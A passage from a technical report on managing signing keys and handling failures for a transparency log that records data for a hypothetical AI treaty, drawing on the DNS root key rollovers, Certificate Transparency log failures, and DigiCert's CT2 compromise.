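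1. By June of year 12, the custodian generates log-e in a secure signing device, copies it to a second device and signs a test message with each. Without the second device, a hardware fault could stop the log until the parties agreed on another key.
2. On 1 July, the holders of the list keys issue version 7 of the key list. It gives log-e a signing period from 1 October of year 12 to 31 December of year 15. If they skip this step, verifiers will ignore log-e's signatures, and the log will seem to stop when log-d does.
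3. The custodian waits three months while everyone loads the list. The witnesses are the most urgent, because a witness refuses any checkpoint without a signature it can verify. If three of the five still lack log-e when log-d stops, no new checkpoint can reach the quorum.
4. From 1 October, the custodian signs every checkpoint with both keys, and a verifier that knows either one can accept it. Without this overlap, every verifier with an old list would fail on the same day.
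5. During the overlap, the custodian now and then sends the witnesses a checkpoint signed only with log-e. If a witness refuses, the custodian sends the checkpoint again with both signatures and contacts the witness about its list. Without this test, a witness could rely on log-d's signature for three months and then fail on 1 January.
6. After 31 December, the custodian signs only with log-e, and the witnesses refuse new checkpoints signed only with log-d. The public half of log-d stays on the list as a retired key, so that inspectors can still check the checkpoints that only log-d signed. If the witnesses went on accepting new signatures from log-d, a thief with the key could still ask them for cosignatures.
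7. The custodian destroys every copy of log-d's private half while representatives of the other parties watch. Otherwise a thief has the rest of the treaty to find one.

A checkpoint from the overlap might look like this:

```
ai-treaty-log-1
9120446
(root hash)

— ai-treaty-log-1 (signature made with log-d)
— ai-treaty-log-1 (signature made with log-e)
— witness-1 (cosignature, 5 November Y12)
— witness-2 (cosignature, 5 November Y12)
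— witness-4 (cosignature, 5 November Y12)
```

Each witness signs only once, because a cosignature covers the checkpoint's text and the date but not the custodian's signatures.

The overlap weakens security, since a thief can use whichever of the two keys is easier to steal. An overlap of three months in every three years adds about 8 per cent to the time log keys are exposed. If the custodian kept two keys in use permanently, the exposure would double.

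### Replacing a witness key

Witness 2 follows the same sequence, but it also has to preserve the last checkpoint it cosigned, which is separate from the key. If the institution installs the new key on a new machine without copying the checkpoint, the machine has nothing to compare with and will cosign whichever history the custodian sends first. It is safer for one machine to keep the saved checkpoint and sign with both keys during the overlap.

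For those three months, witness 2 adds two cosignatures to each checkpoint, and verifiers must count them as one. Software that counts keys instead of witnesses would accept witness 2 and one other institution as a quorum of three. This is one reason for the key list to name the witness beside each key.

The witnesses also need to take turns changing their keys. A verifier with an out-of-date key list can still reach a quorum of three if it doesn't recognize two of the witness keys. If three witnesses finish changing keys in the same month, that verifier will reject every new checkpoint, even though nobody has cheated. If only one witness changes its key at a time, the verifier can still reach a quorum when another witness is offline.

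### Closing the log every year instead

Because a Certificate Transparency log's key is fixed, operators run each log for only a short time. They divide their logs into shards, each with its own key, and each shard accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, usually six months or a year. Once that period is over, every certificate in the shard has expired, and the operator can shut the shard down without affecting any website.

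Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has a public log called Rekor. It is a closer match for a treaty because people may check a software signature years after the software is released. Rekor's operators also close one log and open another with a new key, and the names of the current logs include the year. Software packages can carry their own inclusion proofs, so users don't have to contact the old log, but they still need its public key, which Sigstore distributes with The Update Framework.

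Under a treaty, this approach would produce thirty logs, each with a single key of its own. Each key would sign for about a year and then stop for good. Someone who stole the year-12 key could not use it to alter the records of year 5.

The boundary between logs is difficult to secure because a consistency proof cannot cross it. The custodian should make the old log's final checkpoint the first record of the new log, and the witnesses should refuse to cosign any further growth of the old one. Otherwise, the custodian could add records to the year-12 log in year 15. A data centre's December records may also arrive in January, which could cause disputes about which log they belong in. Certificate Transparency avoids such disputes by assigning each certificate to a log according to its expiry date. A treaty could assign records by their dates in the same way, but the custodian would have to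 keep the old log open for a few weeks after the new one starts, with both keys in use.

Yearly logs would be reasonable if there were too many records for one log to handle easily. Otherwise, a single log looks simpler. The parties could still keep the most useful part of the yearly method by exchanging printed copies of the day's last cosigned checkpoint each 31 December, because someone who later stole a key could not change the printed copies.

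### The DNS root key

ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, holds the root key signing key (root KSK) at the top of DNSSEC. Every resolver that checks DNSSEC signatures must trust this key, and few organisations have replaced a key that so many strangers rely on. ICANN replaced it in October 2018 and again in October 2026, both times using the 30-day waiting rule.

*Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes the first replacement of the root key from start to finish. ICANN first used the key in 2010 and expected to change it after five years. Planning started in 2013, stopped when the US government announced that it would give up its oversight of the root, and resumed in 2015. ICANN did not generate the new key until October 2016. It published the key in July 2017 and intended to start signing with it on 11 October that year. The planners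 thought that, in the worst case, up to 13 per cent of internet users might lose the ability to look up names.

ICANN postponed the change two weeks before the planned date. A new protocol had begun to let resolvers report which root keys they trusted, and a significant number reported only the old one. The reports were hard to interpret. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), some resolvers reported keys that had never belonged to the root, and others seemed to contradict themselves, perhaps because several machines shared one address. ICANN could wait because the old key was sound and there was no urgent security reason to replace it, as CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) explained at the time. Researchers used the extra year to find out which machines were sending the reports, and estimated that the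 change would harm only a few users.

They were right. ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2018, and Arends, in *Root Zone KSK Rollover update*, listed one very minor complaint to ICANN, fewer than ten reports elsewhere, and two outages at internet providers, in Ireland and Vermont, that might have been connected. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) put the problems well below the threshold the ICANN community had defined for going back to the old key. Treaty parties would be wise to set such a threshold beforehand too, because during an outage each side may have its own reasons for wanting to continue or go back.

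A different problem, which users could not see, appeared after ICANN revoked the old key in January 2019. Requests for the root's keys rose to 75 times their earlier level and made up about 7 per cent of the traffic at Verisign's root servers, according to a post by Verisign's Duane Wessels that Global IP Action (2019) reproduced. Müller and colleagues explain that a resolver that finds no key it trusts may keep sending requests, since it stores a failure for much less time than a successful answer. A treaty log with five witnesses will not face traffic on that scale, but its custodian should expect some faults to show up only when the old key disappears.

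ICANN planned to replace the key every three years from then on. In 2021 the pandemic prevented participants in its signing ceremonies from travelling. In 2023 ICANN generated a new key but had to abandon it. Wessels and Arends explain that the manufacturer had ended support for the hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that hold the key, so the key would have lasted longer than the devices. ICANN moved to another manufacturer's devices and generated a new key in 2024.

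It published that key on 11 January 2025, 21 months before the key was due to sign anything. After about 500 days, more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it, much as in the first replacement. Wessels and Arends advised the remaining administrators to check that their software could write to the folder where it stores trusted keys, because a resolver that cannot save the new key will not have it when the old one stops signing. Inspection devices with read-only memory would have the same problem.

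The switch took place on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement that the change went to plan and that it was looking into reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages in the first days. One administrator reported that mail had piled up on servers running older versions of Ubuntu, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key. Müller and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that the designers of the 30-day rule had not considered cheap home routers that are hard to update. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Revocation was the step that caused the surge in traffic last time.

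The first DNS root key was supposed to last five years and the second three, but both lasted about eight. The delays came from a transfer of political oversight, unclear measurements, a pandemic and ageing hardware, not from any weakness in the cryptography. A treaty custodian could easily face all four problems in thirty years. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) gives 2029, 2032 and 2035 as the next planned dates. The 2029 change may also introduce a new signature algorithm, which is harder than replacing one key with another of the same kind.

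The evidence from the root is encouraging, but rotation under a treaty would be easier in one way and harder in another. ICANN had to rely on voluntary, confusing reports from resolvers whose owners it mostly did not know, whereas a custodian can test each of five witnesses directly. However, resolver operators want the system to work, as do states that exchange passport keys, and a party to a treaty might not.

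### Microsoft's 2016 key

ICANN's delays did no known harm because nobody had stolen the old key. In 2023, however, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that give people access to their email. Duo's *CSRB*, quoting the US Cyber Safety Review Board's report on the intrusion, reports that Microsoft issued the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021, but put this off because of difficulties in strengthening the system around it. Two years later, Microsoft's services still accepted the key's signatures, even for business accounts, although it should have worked only for consumer ones.

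According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*, Microsoft staff changed these keys by hand, and not often, until the process caused a major cloud outage in 2021. The company then stopped replacing them altogether. It could not establish how the intruders had obtained the key.

The treaty's key list gives each key one job and an end date. Those limits would have prevented both errors, but only if the verifiers' software enforced them. Operators often leave old keys in place. Wessels and Arends report that about 3.5 per cent of the resolvers that send reports still trust the root key from 2010, which ICANN revoked in 2019. That key is harmless because ICANN deleted its copies of the private half. A custodian should both enforce end dates and destroy old keys, because the two measures protect against different mistakes.

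Microsoft's outage also shows how operators can come to abandon a rotation policy. People who change keys rarely and by hand are more likely to make mistakes, and after a serious failure they may decide not to rotate the next key.

### How often to rotate

The table compares three signing periods for the six keys in the treaty example. It assumes that thefts happen at random times and go unnoticed. The last column assumes that one key change in fifty fails badly enough to stop the log or a witness.

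| Signing period | Key changes in 30 years | Average time a thief can use a stolen key | Expected number of failed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 174 | 6 months | 3.5 |
| 3 years | 54 | 18 months | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 12 | 5 years | 0.2 |

Frequent rotation does not reduce the number of thefts in this model. There are always six keys to steal, and at the earlier guess of a 1 per cent chance of theft per key per year, the parties should expect about 1.8 thefts over the treaty, whatever the signing period. Rotation only shortens the time a thief can benefit from a stolen key. If the thief still has access to the device, rotation does not do even that, because the thief can take the new key as well. Each new key should therefore be created in a device that the parties have just inspected, or in a different device from the old key.

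The failure rate is a guess too, and it probably isn't the same in every row. Arends notes that people forget the details of procedures they seldom carry out, so a team that changes keys every year should make fewer mistakes each time. NIST generally favours short periods but warns that frequent manual changes can expose keys more, and that short periods may do more harm than good where an interruption is the main worry. That warning applies strongly to a treaty log, because if the log stops for two days, the other side may suspect that the custodian is hiding something.

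Replacing each log and witness key every three years seems a sensible compromise. That interval is at the upper end of NIST's range, and with six keys it means one change every six months, which is often enough to keep staff in practice. The keys could be replaced in the following order, with the log key changing at the end of year 12, as in the worked case.

| Treaty years | January to June | July to December |
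|---|---|---|
| 10, 13, 16 and so on | witness 2 | witness 3 |
| 11, 14, 17 and so on | witness 1 | witness 4 |
| 12, 15, 18 and so on | witness 5 | log key |

To set up this pattern, some witnesses would have to replace their first keys early. The parties would also need a new key list every July, covering the changes of the following twelve months. That would mean about thirty versions over the life of the treaty instead of the fifteen in the earlier example, and a device that had missed six years would have to load about six files. A separate list for each change would be slightly more flexible, but every new version gives a bloc another chance to withhold its signatures.

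The list keys can last longer, perhaps ten years. The DNS root has a similar division. ICANN's root key signs a second key, which does the everyday signing and changes every three months without resolver operators having to do anything. In the treaty, verifiers can similarly learn a new log key from the list, but a new list key has to reach them through the chain of old versions. Ten years is well beyond NIST's range for a signing key. It may still be acceptable because each holder needs its list key only about once a year and can otherwise keep it in a safe, and because a thief would need four of the five keys.

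Before generating any key, its owner should check that the manufacturer will support the device until the key's signing period ends. When a key change still runs late, the holders of the list keys could extend the old key's signing period once, by up to a year, in a new version of the list, so that every verifier can see the new end date. If a bloc refuses to sign either the extension or the replacement, the witnesses will have to stop cosigning when the period ends. Pre-rotation can prevent this if each list also gives the date from which the next log key may sign. The custodian could then reveal log-f in year 15 and continue without another vote.

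## How faulty logs have been retired

A log can become unreliable even when its custodian changes keys on schedule. A disk may fail, an engineer may restore the wrong backup, or records may arrive faster than the software can add them. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures of Certificate Transparency logs from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Only one of the fatal failures involved a compromised key. In the other 15, browser makers had to decide what to do about a log that had lost entries, shown conflicting histories or gone offline, and how far to trust the promises it had already issued.

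### Chrome's log states

Google Chrome gives every log a state. A new log is "pending" while Google tests it and "qualified" once Google adds it to Chrome's list. It becomes "usable" when every copy of Chrome that still enforces the rules has a list that includes it, which can take ten weeks. After that, the state determines how much weight Chrome gives the log's promises.

| State | New promises | Promises already made |
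|---|---|---|
| Usable | Chrome accepts them | full value |
| Read-only | the operator has agreed to make none | full value |
| Retired | Chrome ignores any dated after the cut-off | reduced value |
| Rejected | Chrome ignores them | no value |

A promise from a retired log still counts toward the two or three that a certificate needs, but Google Chrome requires at least one promise from a log that is live (qualified, usable or read-only) when it checks the certificate. Suppose a 90-day certificate has promises from logs P and Q, run by different companies. If Google retires P, the certificate still works because Q is live. If Google then retires Q too, the certificate fails and the website's owner has to get a new one.

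Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team explained this rule in the thread *Google Aviator incident under investigation* (Hadfield, 2016). Once people stop watching a log, its operator could sign a promise today and backdate it by two years. A promise from a live log gives the browser at least one date it can trust.

An operator who wants to stop taking certificates can ask for read-only status. Google then publishes the log's final size. If that size is 4,000,000 and a later checkpoint covers 4,000,001 entries, anyone can see that the operator added an entry after the log closed. Without the published figure, an outsider who saw the log grow would not know whether the growth was allowed. Closed logs do sometimes grow. For example, *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* includes a report that this log came back online in January 2022 with 1,780 new entries, all dated a week earlier.

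A log becomes "rejected" when all its certificates have expired or it fails Google's initial tests. Google keeps an internal record of a rejected log's key so that nobody can reuse it for a new log.

### Eight failures

In this table, "reduced" and "full" have the same meanings as above. Google used to call retired logs "disqualified".

| Log | Fault | Evidence | Decision | Old promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
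| Izenpe, May 2016 | Test log and live log shared a key | A valid promise with no entry in the live log | Removal, cut-off 30 May 2016 | reduced |
| Google Aviator, Oct 2016 | Entries up to 2.2 hours late | Google's own monitoring | Freeze on 1 Dec 2016 | full |
| Venafi, Feb 2017 | Checkpoint signed from an old backup | Two checkpoints that no proof could connect | Removal, cut-off at the last good checkpoint | reduced |
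| StartCom, Dec 2017 | 85 promised entries missing | Outside audit of promises | Freeze by the operator, then removal | reduced |
| WoSign, Dec 2017 | At least 18 promised entries missing | A promise more than a year old with no entry | Removal, cut-off 12 Feb 2018 | reduced |
| DigiCert Yeti 2022, June 2021 | One flipped bit | Recomputed root did not match the signed one | Read-only, later retirement | reduced after retirement |
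| DigiCert Nessie 2025, March 2025 | Overloaded database dropped entries | Operator's report and Chrome's audits of promises | Retirement, cut-off 15 April 2025 | reduced |
| DigiCert Yeti 2025, July 2025 | Unrecoverable errors | Report on Chrome's mailing list | Retirement, cut-off 24 July 2025 | reduced |

Google usually gives about two weeks' notice so that certificate authorities can switch to other logs before the cut-off. It sets an earlier cut-off when the log's latest entries are in doubt. After database failures at two other DigiCert logs, DeBlasio (2022) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* on 30 September that their cut-off had been the day before.

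### Conflicting histories

Izenpe, a Basque certificate authority, ran a live public log and a little-watched test log. Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, describes sending a certificate to the test log and getting back a promise that verified under the live log's key. More than 24 hours later, the live log still did not contain the certificate. Izenpe admitted the mistake and said it affected only one certificate from an authority that browsers trusted. Ayer, who runs a log-monitoring service, still called for the log's removal, arguing that the whole system would be worthless if an operator could excuse a contradictory checkpoint by saying it came from a different log. Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, announced the removal four days after Edgecombe's report.

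During an Amazon cloud outage, Venafi's server restarted from an old backup and signed a checkpoint for 90,161 entries, although it had already signed one for 90,167. Nine monitors received the wrong checkpoint in the two minutes before Venafi noticed. Venafi then restored the correct data and said it had lost no certificates.

In the thread *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017), Ben Laurie of Google argued against removing Venafi's log. If every certificate was now in the log, Laurie said, Venafi had met the intent of the rules. Ayer replied that any program that came across the bad checkpoint would keep reporting misbehaviour unless someone built a system for revoking checkpoints. Google removed the log. Sleevi, in *Disqualify the Venafi CT Log*, set the cut-off at 18:42 on the day of the outage, nearly four hours before the bad checkpoint.

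Witnesses could have prevented this argument. In the treaty example, they would already have saved the checkpoint for 90,167 entries and refused to cosign a smaller one. The custodian could then have restored its data and carried on.

### Missing and late entries

Certificate Transparency lets an operator issue a promise to log a certificate and add the certificate later, usually within 24 hours. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes how a dishonest operator can exploit this delay by never adding the certificate, which it calls an omission attack. Consistency proofs do not reveal the omission, because the log is still append-only. To detect it, an auditor needs to get the promise from outside the log and look for the matching entry.

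Several groups found that StartCom's log had promised to add certificates and then failed to add them. Sleevi (2017), in *StartCom Log misbehaving*, reported that Google had found promises with no matching entries. Cloudflare reported that 2 of the 2,170 certificate chains it had submitted in under three weeks were missing. Ayer then checked every promise embedded in publicly logged certificates and found 85 that StartCom had not kept. Within days, Edgecombe (2017), in *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD*, showed the same fault in the log of WoSign, a company related to StartCom. According to O'Brien (2018), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, WoSign's operator gave too little detail about the cause and no adequate assurance that the fault would not happen again.

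Google now audits promises routinely and confirmed the missing entries at Nessie 2025. DigiCert reported in the thread *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) that the database's disks had half the capacity they needed. Monitoring software had sent alerts for days, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. DigiCert blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

A treaty log can avoid most of this by not issuing promises. Ayer recommends that operators return a receipt only after they have signed and stored a checkpoint that covers the new entry. With hourly checkpoints, a data centre would wait up to an hour for its receipt, which would do little harm. If no receipt arrived, the device that sent the record should raise an alarm, because without a promise it would have no proof that the custodian had received the record.

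Aviator's only fault was that it published some entries late. A surge of submissions in October 2016 created a backlog, and some certificates took 26.2 hours to appear instead of the permitted 24. Google's browser team had to judge a log that Google itself operated. Sleevi saw a case for removing Aviator to avoid any suggestion of favouritism, but noted that the delay could have hidden a bad certificate for only about two extra hours. Other log operators urged leniency, and Rob Stradling of the certificate authority Comodo asked who could comply with the policy if Google couldn't.

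Google froze the Aviator log. The timetable posted by Paul Hadfield is a good model for closing any log in an orderly way. Aviator stopped accepting certificates, kept signing for another 24 hours so that every promised entry could be added, then stopped signing permanently. Google would then announce the final checkpoint.

### Damaged logs

Yeti 2022, a log for certificates that expired in 2022, failed because a single bit was flipped. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) describes recomputing the root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries and getting a different root from the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the difference to one entry, then flipped each bit of that entry's correct hash in turn until the result fitted the tree. A hardware error or a cosmic ray had probably changed the bit before DigiCert signed the checkpoint.

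DigiCert could not repair the log. Correcting the hash would have contradicted a checkpoint it had already published, and finding an entry that produced the wrong hash is infeasible with SHA-256. Ayer pointed out on Chrome's mailing list that nobody could ever audit the promise for that entry.

Witnesses would not have caught this error, since they never read the records. A custodian should therefore recompute new entries' hashes from the stored records before signing. If an error still gets through, the treaty parties could be more forgiving than Google was and keep using the log, with the custodian logging the damaged record again with a note. The one-bit difference is strong evidence that no other record is hidden there, since nobody could feasibly find one whose hash came so close.

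Yeti 2025 failed after months of warnings. At the start of April 2025, DigiCert said that the log held 1.25 billion entries, more than the company had ever tested, and recommended closing it. DeBlasio agreed that it should close soon, but not immediately, because DigiCert had no other log for certificates expiring in the first half of the year. A replacement would have taken about 100 days to test and distribute. *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* (Blevins, 2025) records that the log became overloaded later that month and that DigiCert added twelve servers. In July, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced that the log had had unrecoverable errors. *Nessie 2025 and Yeti 2025 shutdown* (Roos, 2026) gave a date in January for switching off both logs, and volunteers finished copying their contents a week before that date.

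### When redundancy runs out

Website visitors noticed none of the seven log failures before Yeti 2022, according to Ayer, because certificates carried promises from other logs. The worst documented breakage followed a planned closure. Google retired several of its own older logs on 1 May 2022 to simplify its operations. In the thread *Retiring several Google CT logs in Chrome on 01 May 2022* (O'Brien, 2022), a certificate authority soon reported that Chrome was blocking a customer's website. The site's certificate was valid for 27 months and had promises from four logs, and all four had now retired. (One was DigiCert's CT2, whose key an intruder may have reached.)

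Ayer calculated that Google should have waited until 13 September, when the last affected certificates would have expired. A later Google Chrome presentation gives 15 September as the date those logs were retired, so Google seems to have delayed the change.

After just over two years, none of that certificate's logs was still live. A treaty record would have to last thirty years, and no reasonable number of promises could guarantee that one of the logs that made them would still be running.

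### How Chrome judges an incident

During the Aviator debate, Peter Bowen complained that Chrome had published a policy without the threat model behind it. Google has since explained more. On 3 October 2025, *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* (DeBlasio, 2025) announced a revision that describes how the Chrome team assesses an incident's severity and how it is likely to respond. The revision took effect immediately, but the team said it would enforce it only going forward.

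Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* expects operators to watch for conditions that could lead to a violation, fix problems promptly and keep a public mailing list informed. The Chrome team then reviews all available information, including the operator's response. If an operator cannot meet every requirement during an incident, the policy encourages it to prioritize adding promised entries over accepting new ones. According to a Google Chrome presentation from the same month, an engineer aims to respond within 24 hours, checks whether the monitoring is at fault, and looks at what removing the log would break.

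Google says in its description of Chrome's log states that it cannot distinguish deliberate violations from accidental ones, so it treats serious or sustained violations as having the highest severity in either case. Google also reserves the right in its policy to remove a log "at any time, and for any reason".

### Distrust from a date onward

Browser makers can withdraw trust from a certificate authority in a similar way, by rejecting only certificates issued after a chosen date. Deleting the authority's key from their browsers instead would immediately break every website that used it. After a series of compliance failures by Entrust, Google's Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates from a date in November 2024 but continued to accept older ones until they expired.

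A browser cannot rely on a certificate authority to date its certificates honestly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that WoSign had issued probably 50 or more certificates in 2016 but dated them December 2015, to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. Some of them contained log promises dated 2016, which exposed the backdating. For Entrust, Chrome therefore used the earliest date on a certificate's log promises.

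A single log operator could get around that rule by backdating a promise, but backdating a treaty checkpoint would need help from three witnesses. The parties could therefore stop trusting a custodian from year 15 onward without losing the records of the first fourteen years.

### Log states for a treaty

With small changes, the read-only and retired states would suit a treaty log. The key list should give a closed log's final root as well as its size, because two different histories can have the same number of records. A treaty log would not need the "rejected" state, since its records do not expire.

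Receipts from a retired log could also keep their full value. Bowen similarly suggested that, for Aviator, Chrome should accept a promise if the entry was already in the log at its last good checkpoint. Sleevi worried about backdating, which the dated cosignatures in a treaty receipt deal with.

New records need a live log. Let's Encrypt (2025) notes that distrusting a log disrupts everyone who depends on it and leaves fewer logs to rely on. Let's Encrypt and the log operator Geomys have also closed logs voluntarily. If a log has a 3 per cent chance per year of a fatal fault, which is a guess, a treaty with one log would have a 60 per cent chance of losing it at some point in thirty years. If data centres sent every record to two logs, and the parties could replace a failed one in 100 days, the chance of both being out of action at the same time over those thirty years would be about 1.5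 per cent. If the parties needed a year to agree on a replacement, it would be about 5 per cent.

Those figures assume that the two logs fail independently. StartCom's and WoSign's faults came to light in the same month, and in another month DigiCert lost three logs that ran on two different software systems. The second log should therefore have a different custodian as well as different software. Newer software also has faults. In *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, Cloudflare traced missing data in its new logs to a recent change in how they recovered from errors. The same five witnesses could serve both treaty logs, so adding the second would only raise the number of keys from six to seven.

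### No browser maker to decide

*SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, observes that only browser makers can act when the logs expose a bad certificate authority, which concentrates power in a few companies. Browser makers have similar power over the logs themselves. Google can hear everyone's views on a mailing list and then decide alone, usually within weeks. It has little to gain from removing a sound log or keeping a bad one. Aviator was an exception, though the worst suspicion it raised was favouritism.

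Treaty parties would have stronger motives to have a log retired. A custodian whose log contained evidence of a violation might want to discredit it, and could do so in minutes by signing two conflicting checkpoints. A rival might use a two-hour delay as a reason to remove a log that was working well. The custodian would gain little from signing conflicting checkpoints if receipts issued before the cut-off always stayed valid after retirement.

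The treaty could separate faults that anyone can prove from those that somebody has to judge. Sleevi drew this distinction in the StartCom case, where the missing entries could be shown with cryptographic evidence, unlike disputed uptime. Sleevi had removed another log, Certly.IO, in 2016 because its measured uptime had fallen below 99 per cent. Rival states might not accept each other's uptime measurements. They would have much less to argue about if two conflicting checkpoints had valid signatures, particularly if both also had a quorum of cosignatures.

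The treaty could make a log read-only automatically when any party produces such a pair. For outages and delays, two of the five holders of the list keys could suspend a log for 30 days, and four could retire it. Neither bloc could then retire a log alone, but either could suspend one, so the rules should also forbid a vote to suspend the last live log.

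## When a key may have been stolen

Only one of the 16 fatal log failures in Ayer's count involved a key that an intruder may have copied, so operators have far less experience with theft than with failed disks and late entries. Theft is also harder to detect, because a thief who copies a key leaves the original in place, and both copies produce valid signatures. The harm a thief can do depends on which keys they have.

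### What a thief can forge

In the treaty example, verifiers accept a checkpoint if it carries the custodian's signature and cosignatures from at least three of the five witnesses.

| Stolen keys | What the thief can forge | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Log key | New false records at the end of the log | The custodian, within an hour |
| One witness key | One cosignature with any date in the key's signing period | The witness, if somebody shows it the cosignature |
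| Three witness keys | A quorum of cosignatures without a log signature | Any verifier |
| Log key and one witness key | Two conflicting histories, each with a quorum | The honest witnesses, once they compare checkpoints |
| Log key and three witness keys | A complete false history of up to about 18 months | Anyone who has a genuine later checkpoint and sees the false one |

With the log key alone, the thief cannot rewrite old records, because honest witnesses would refuse the inconsistent checkpoint. But the thief can add a false record, because the witnesses never read the records and check the log's signature without knowing who sent the request. Suppose the log has 9,120,446 records. The thief adds a false one, signs a checkpoint for 9,120,447 and sends it to the five witnesses with a correct consistency proof. They all cosign it. Within the hour, the custodian sends its own next checkpoint,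 and the witnesses refuse it because they have already saved a larger log.

The custodian therefore learns of the theft quickly, but its log has stopped. If the thief added only one record, the consistency proof contains that record's hash, so witnesses should keep the latest proof as well as the latest checkpoint. The custodian can then put the hash into its own tree, continue from there and log a note that the entry is false. If the thief added more records, the custodian may lack some of the hashes it needs and would then have to start a successor log from the last genuine checkpoint.

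A thief who also controlled an inspector's connection could hide the false record by continuing to show the inspector an old checkpoint. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a set of design notes, points out that nobody could prove any misbehaviour afterwards, since the log only grew and the witnesses followed their rules. The notes suggest adding a date that witnesses check, and cosignatures now include a date. Under *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a dated cosignature means that the witness had seen no larger version of the log at that time. *tlog witness*, the protocol for requesting cosignatures, requires witnesses to include the date. An inspector who insists on three cosignatures from the past two hours will either see the false record or know that something is wrong.

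An attacker who has stolen the log key and a single witness key can complete the quorum for two conflicting histories, just as one dishonest witness can. Dahlberg (2025) suggested that Sigsum's users require a quorum of 8 out of 15 witnesses. Möller noted that this quorum has the same weakness but still considered it reasonable, because the witnesses were devices of the same type and an attacker who broke into one through its software updates could probably break into all of them. Treaty witnesses should therefore use different hardware and software, because otherwise stealing five keys may be little harder than stealing one.

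A thief with the log key and three witness keys can deceive any verifier who has nothing else to check the forgery against. The forged cosignatures must have dates on which all four keys were valid. Under the rotation order suggested earlier, one of the six keys changes every six months, so the thief can backdate the cosignatures by at most about 18 months if the owners destroyed their earlier private keys. Anyone with a genuine later checkpoint can expose the forgery by asking for a consistency proof, which the thief cannot supply.

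A dishonest custodian already has the log key and would need only the three witness keys. Sigstore's *Threat Model* similarly concludes that if an attacker controls both Sigstore's log and its monitors, nobody reports the forgery, and recovery may require re-signing all earlier material because its timestamps are no longer reliable.

### DigiCert's CT2 log

CT2 was an old Certificate Transparency log run by DigiCert. According to DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020), the company had told the industry that the log would stop signing on 1 May 2020, but postponed the date after feedback. Intruders broke in the night after the original date.

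DigiCert managed the log's servers with Salt, a program in which one machine, the master, sends commands to many others. Böck notes in *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised* that the security company F-Secure had discovered a critical flaw in Salt in March. The master did not properly check who was sending it requests, so anyone who could connect to it could run commands on the servers it managed. Rowley (2020) explained in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that CT2's master was open to the internet because the hosting company had no private network when DigiCert set up the log.

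The intruders may only have wanted computing power. The Hacker News (2020) reported that on the same night, someone used the flaw against Ghost, a blogging platform, to install cryptocurrency-mining software, which overloaded Ghost's servers and revealed the attack. At DigiCert, the intruder ran other services on the machines and did not seem to realise that the signing key was within reach. Rowley doubted that the intruder had taken the key, because doing so would have required knowledge of DigiCert's system and the intruder had made no effort to hide.

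But DigiCert could not rule out that the intruder had asked the master for the key. Matt Palmer, a participant in Chrome's mailing list, asked whether Salt kept a record of such requests, and nobody answered. DigiCert assumed that the intruder had the key, so it made the log read-only.

The table converts the times to UTC. Three of them were candidates for the cut-off, the moment after which the key's signatures would no longer count.

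| Time (UTC) | Event | Possible cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May, 00:00:02 | Last tree head that DigiCert considered good | Yes, DigiCert's second proposal |
| 3 May, about 01:30 | Break-in at Ghost | No |
| 3 May, 02:00 | Break-in at CT2 | Yes, DigiCert's first proposal |
| 4 May, 00:00:40 | CT2 becomes read-only | Yes, Google's choice |
| 19 May | Chrome begins to treat CT2 as retired | No |

Even these times are uncertain. Rowley confirmed that they were in Mountain Standard Time, but DigiCert's public statement gave the earliest as 5 p.m. Mountain Daylight Time, an hour earlier. Rowley also wrote that DigiCert had published the last good tree head at 5:00:00 on Sunday 3 May. If that time was in the same zone, DigiCert published the tree head ten hours after the break-in, so nobody outside the company could have saved a copy before the intruder arrived. The remark may have been a slip,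 and dated cosignatures would have settled the question.

### Why Google chose the latest time

Rowley first suggested distrusting everything after the break-in, then moved the cut-off two hours earlier because no tree signed before the break-in covered the promises made in those two hours. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, announced that Google would instead use the time when the log became read-only. Chrome would therefore count promises made during 22 hours when the intruder may have had the key. Corey Bonnell, another participant in the mailing list, asked why.

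O'Brien replied that the cut-off exists so that certificate authorities know which promises will count when they issue a certificate, and that it was not a judgement about when the key was stolen. Since Chrome also requires a promise from a live log, a cut-off of 2, 4 or 19 May would have protected users equally well. An earlier cut-off would only have broken certificates that authorities had issued in good faith, so Google chose the earliest time that broke none. Google had also considered rejecting the log outright, but that would have broken millions of certificates.

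O'Brien acknowledged that a stolen key might look worse than earlier log failures, but applied Google's usual rule of treating accidents as deliberate. Google cannot tell the two apart. Because certificates need promises from several logs, one misbehaving log is not catastrophic in either case.

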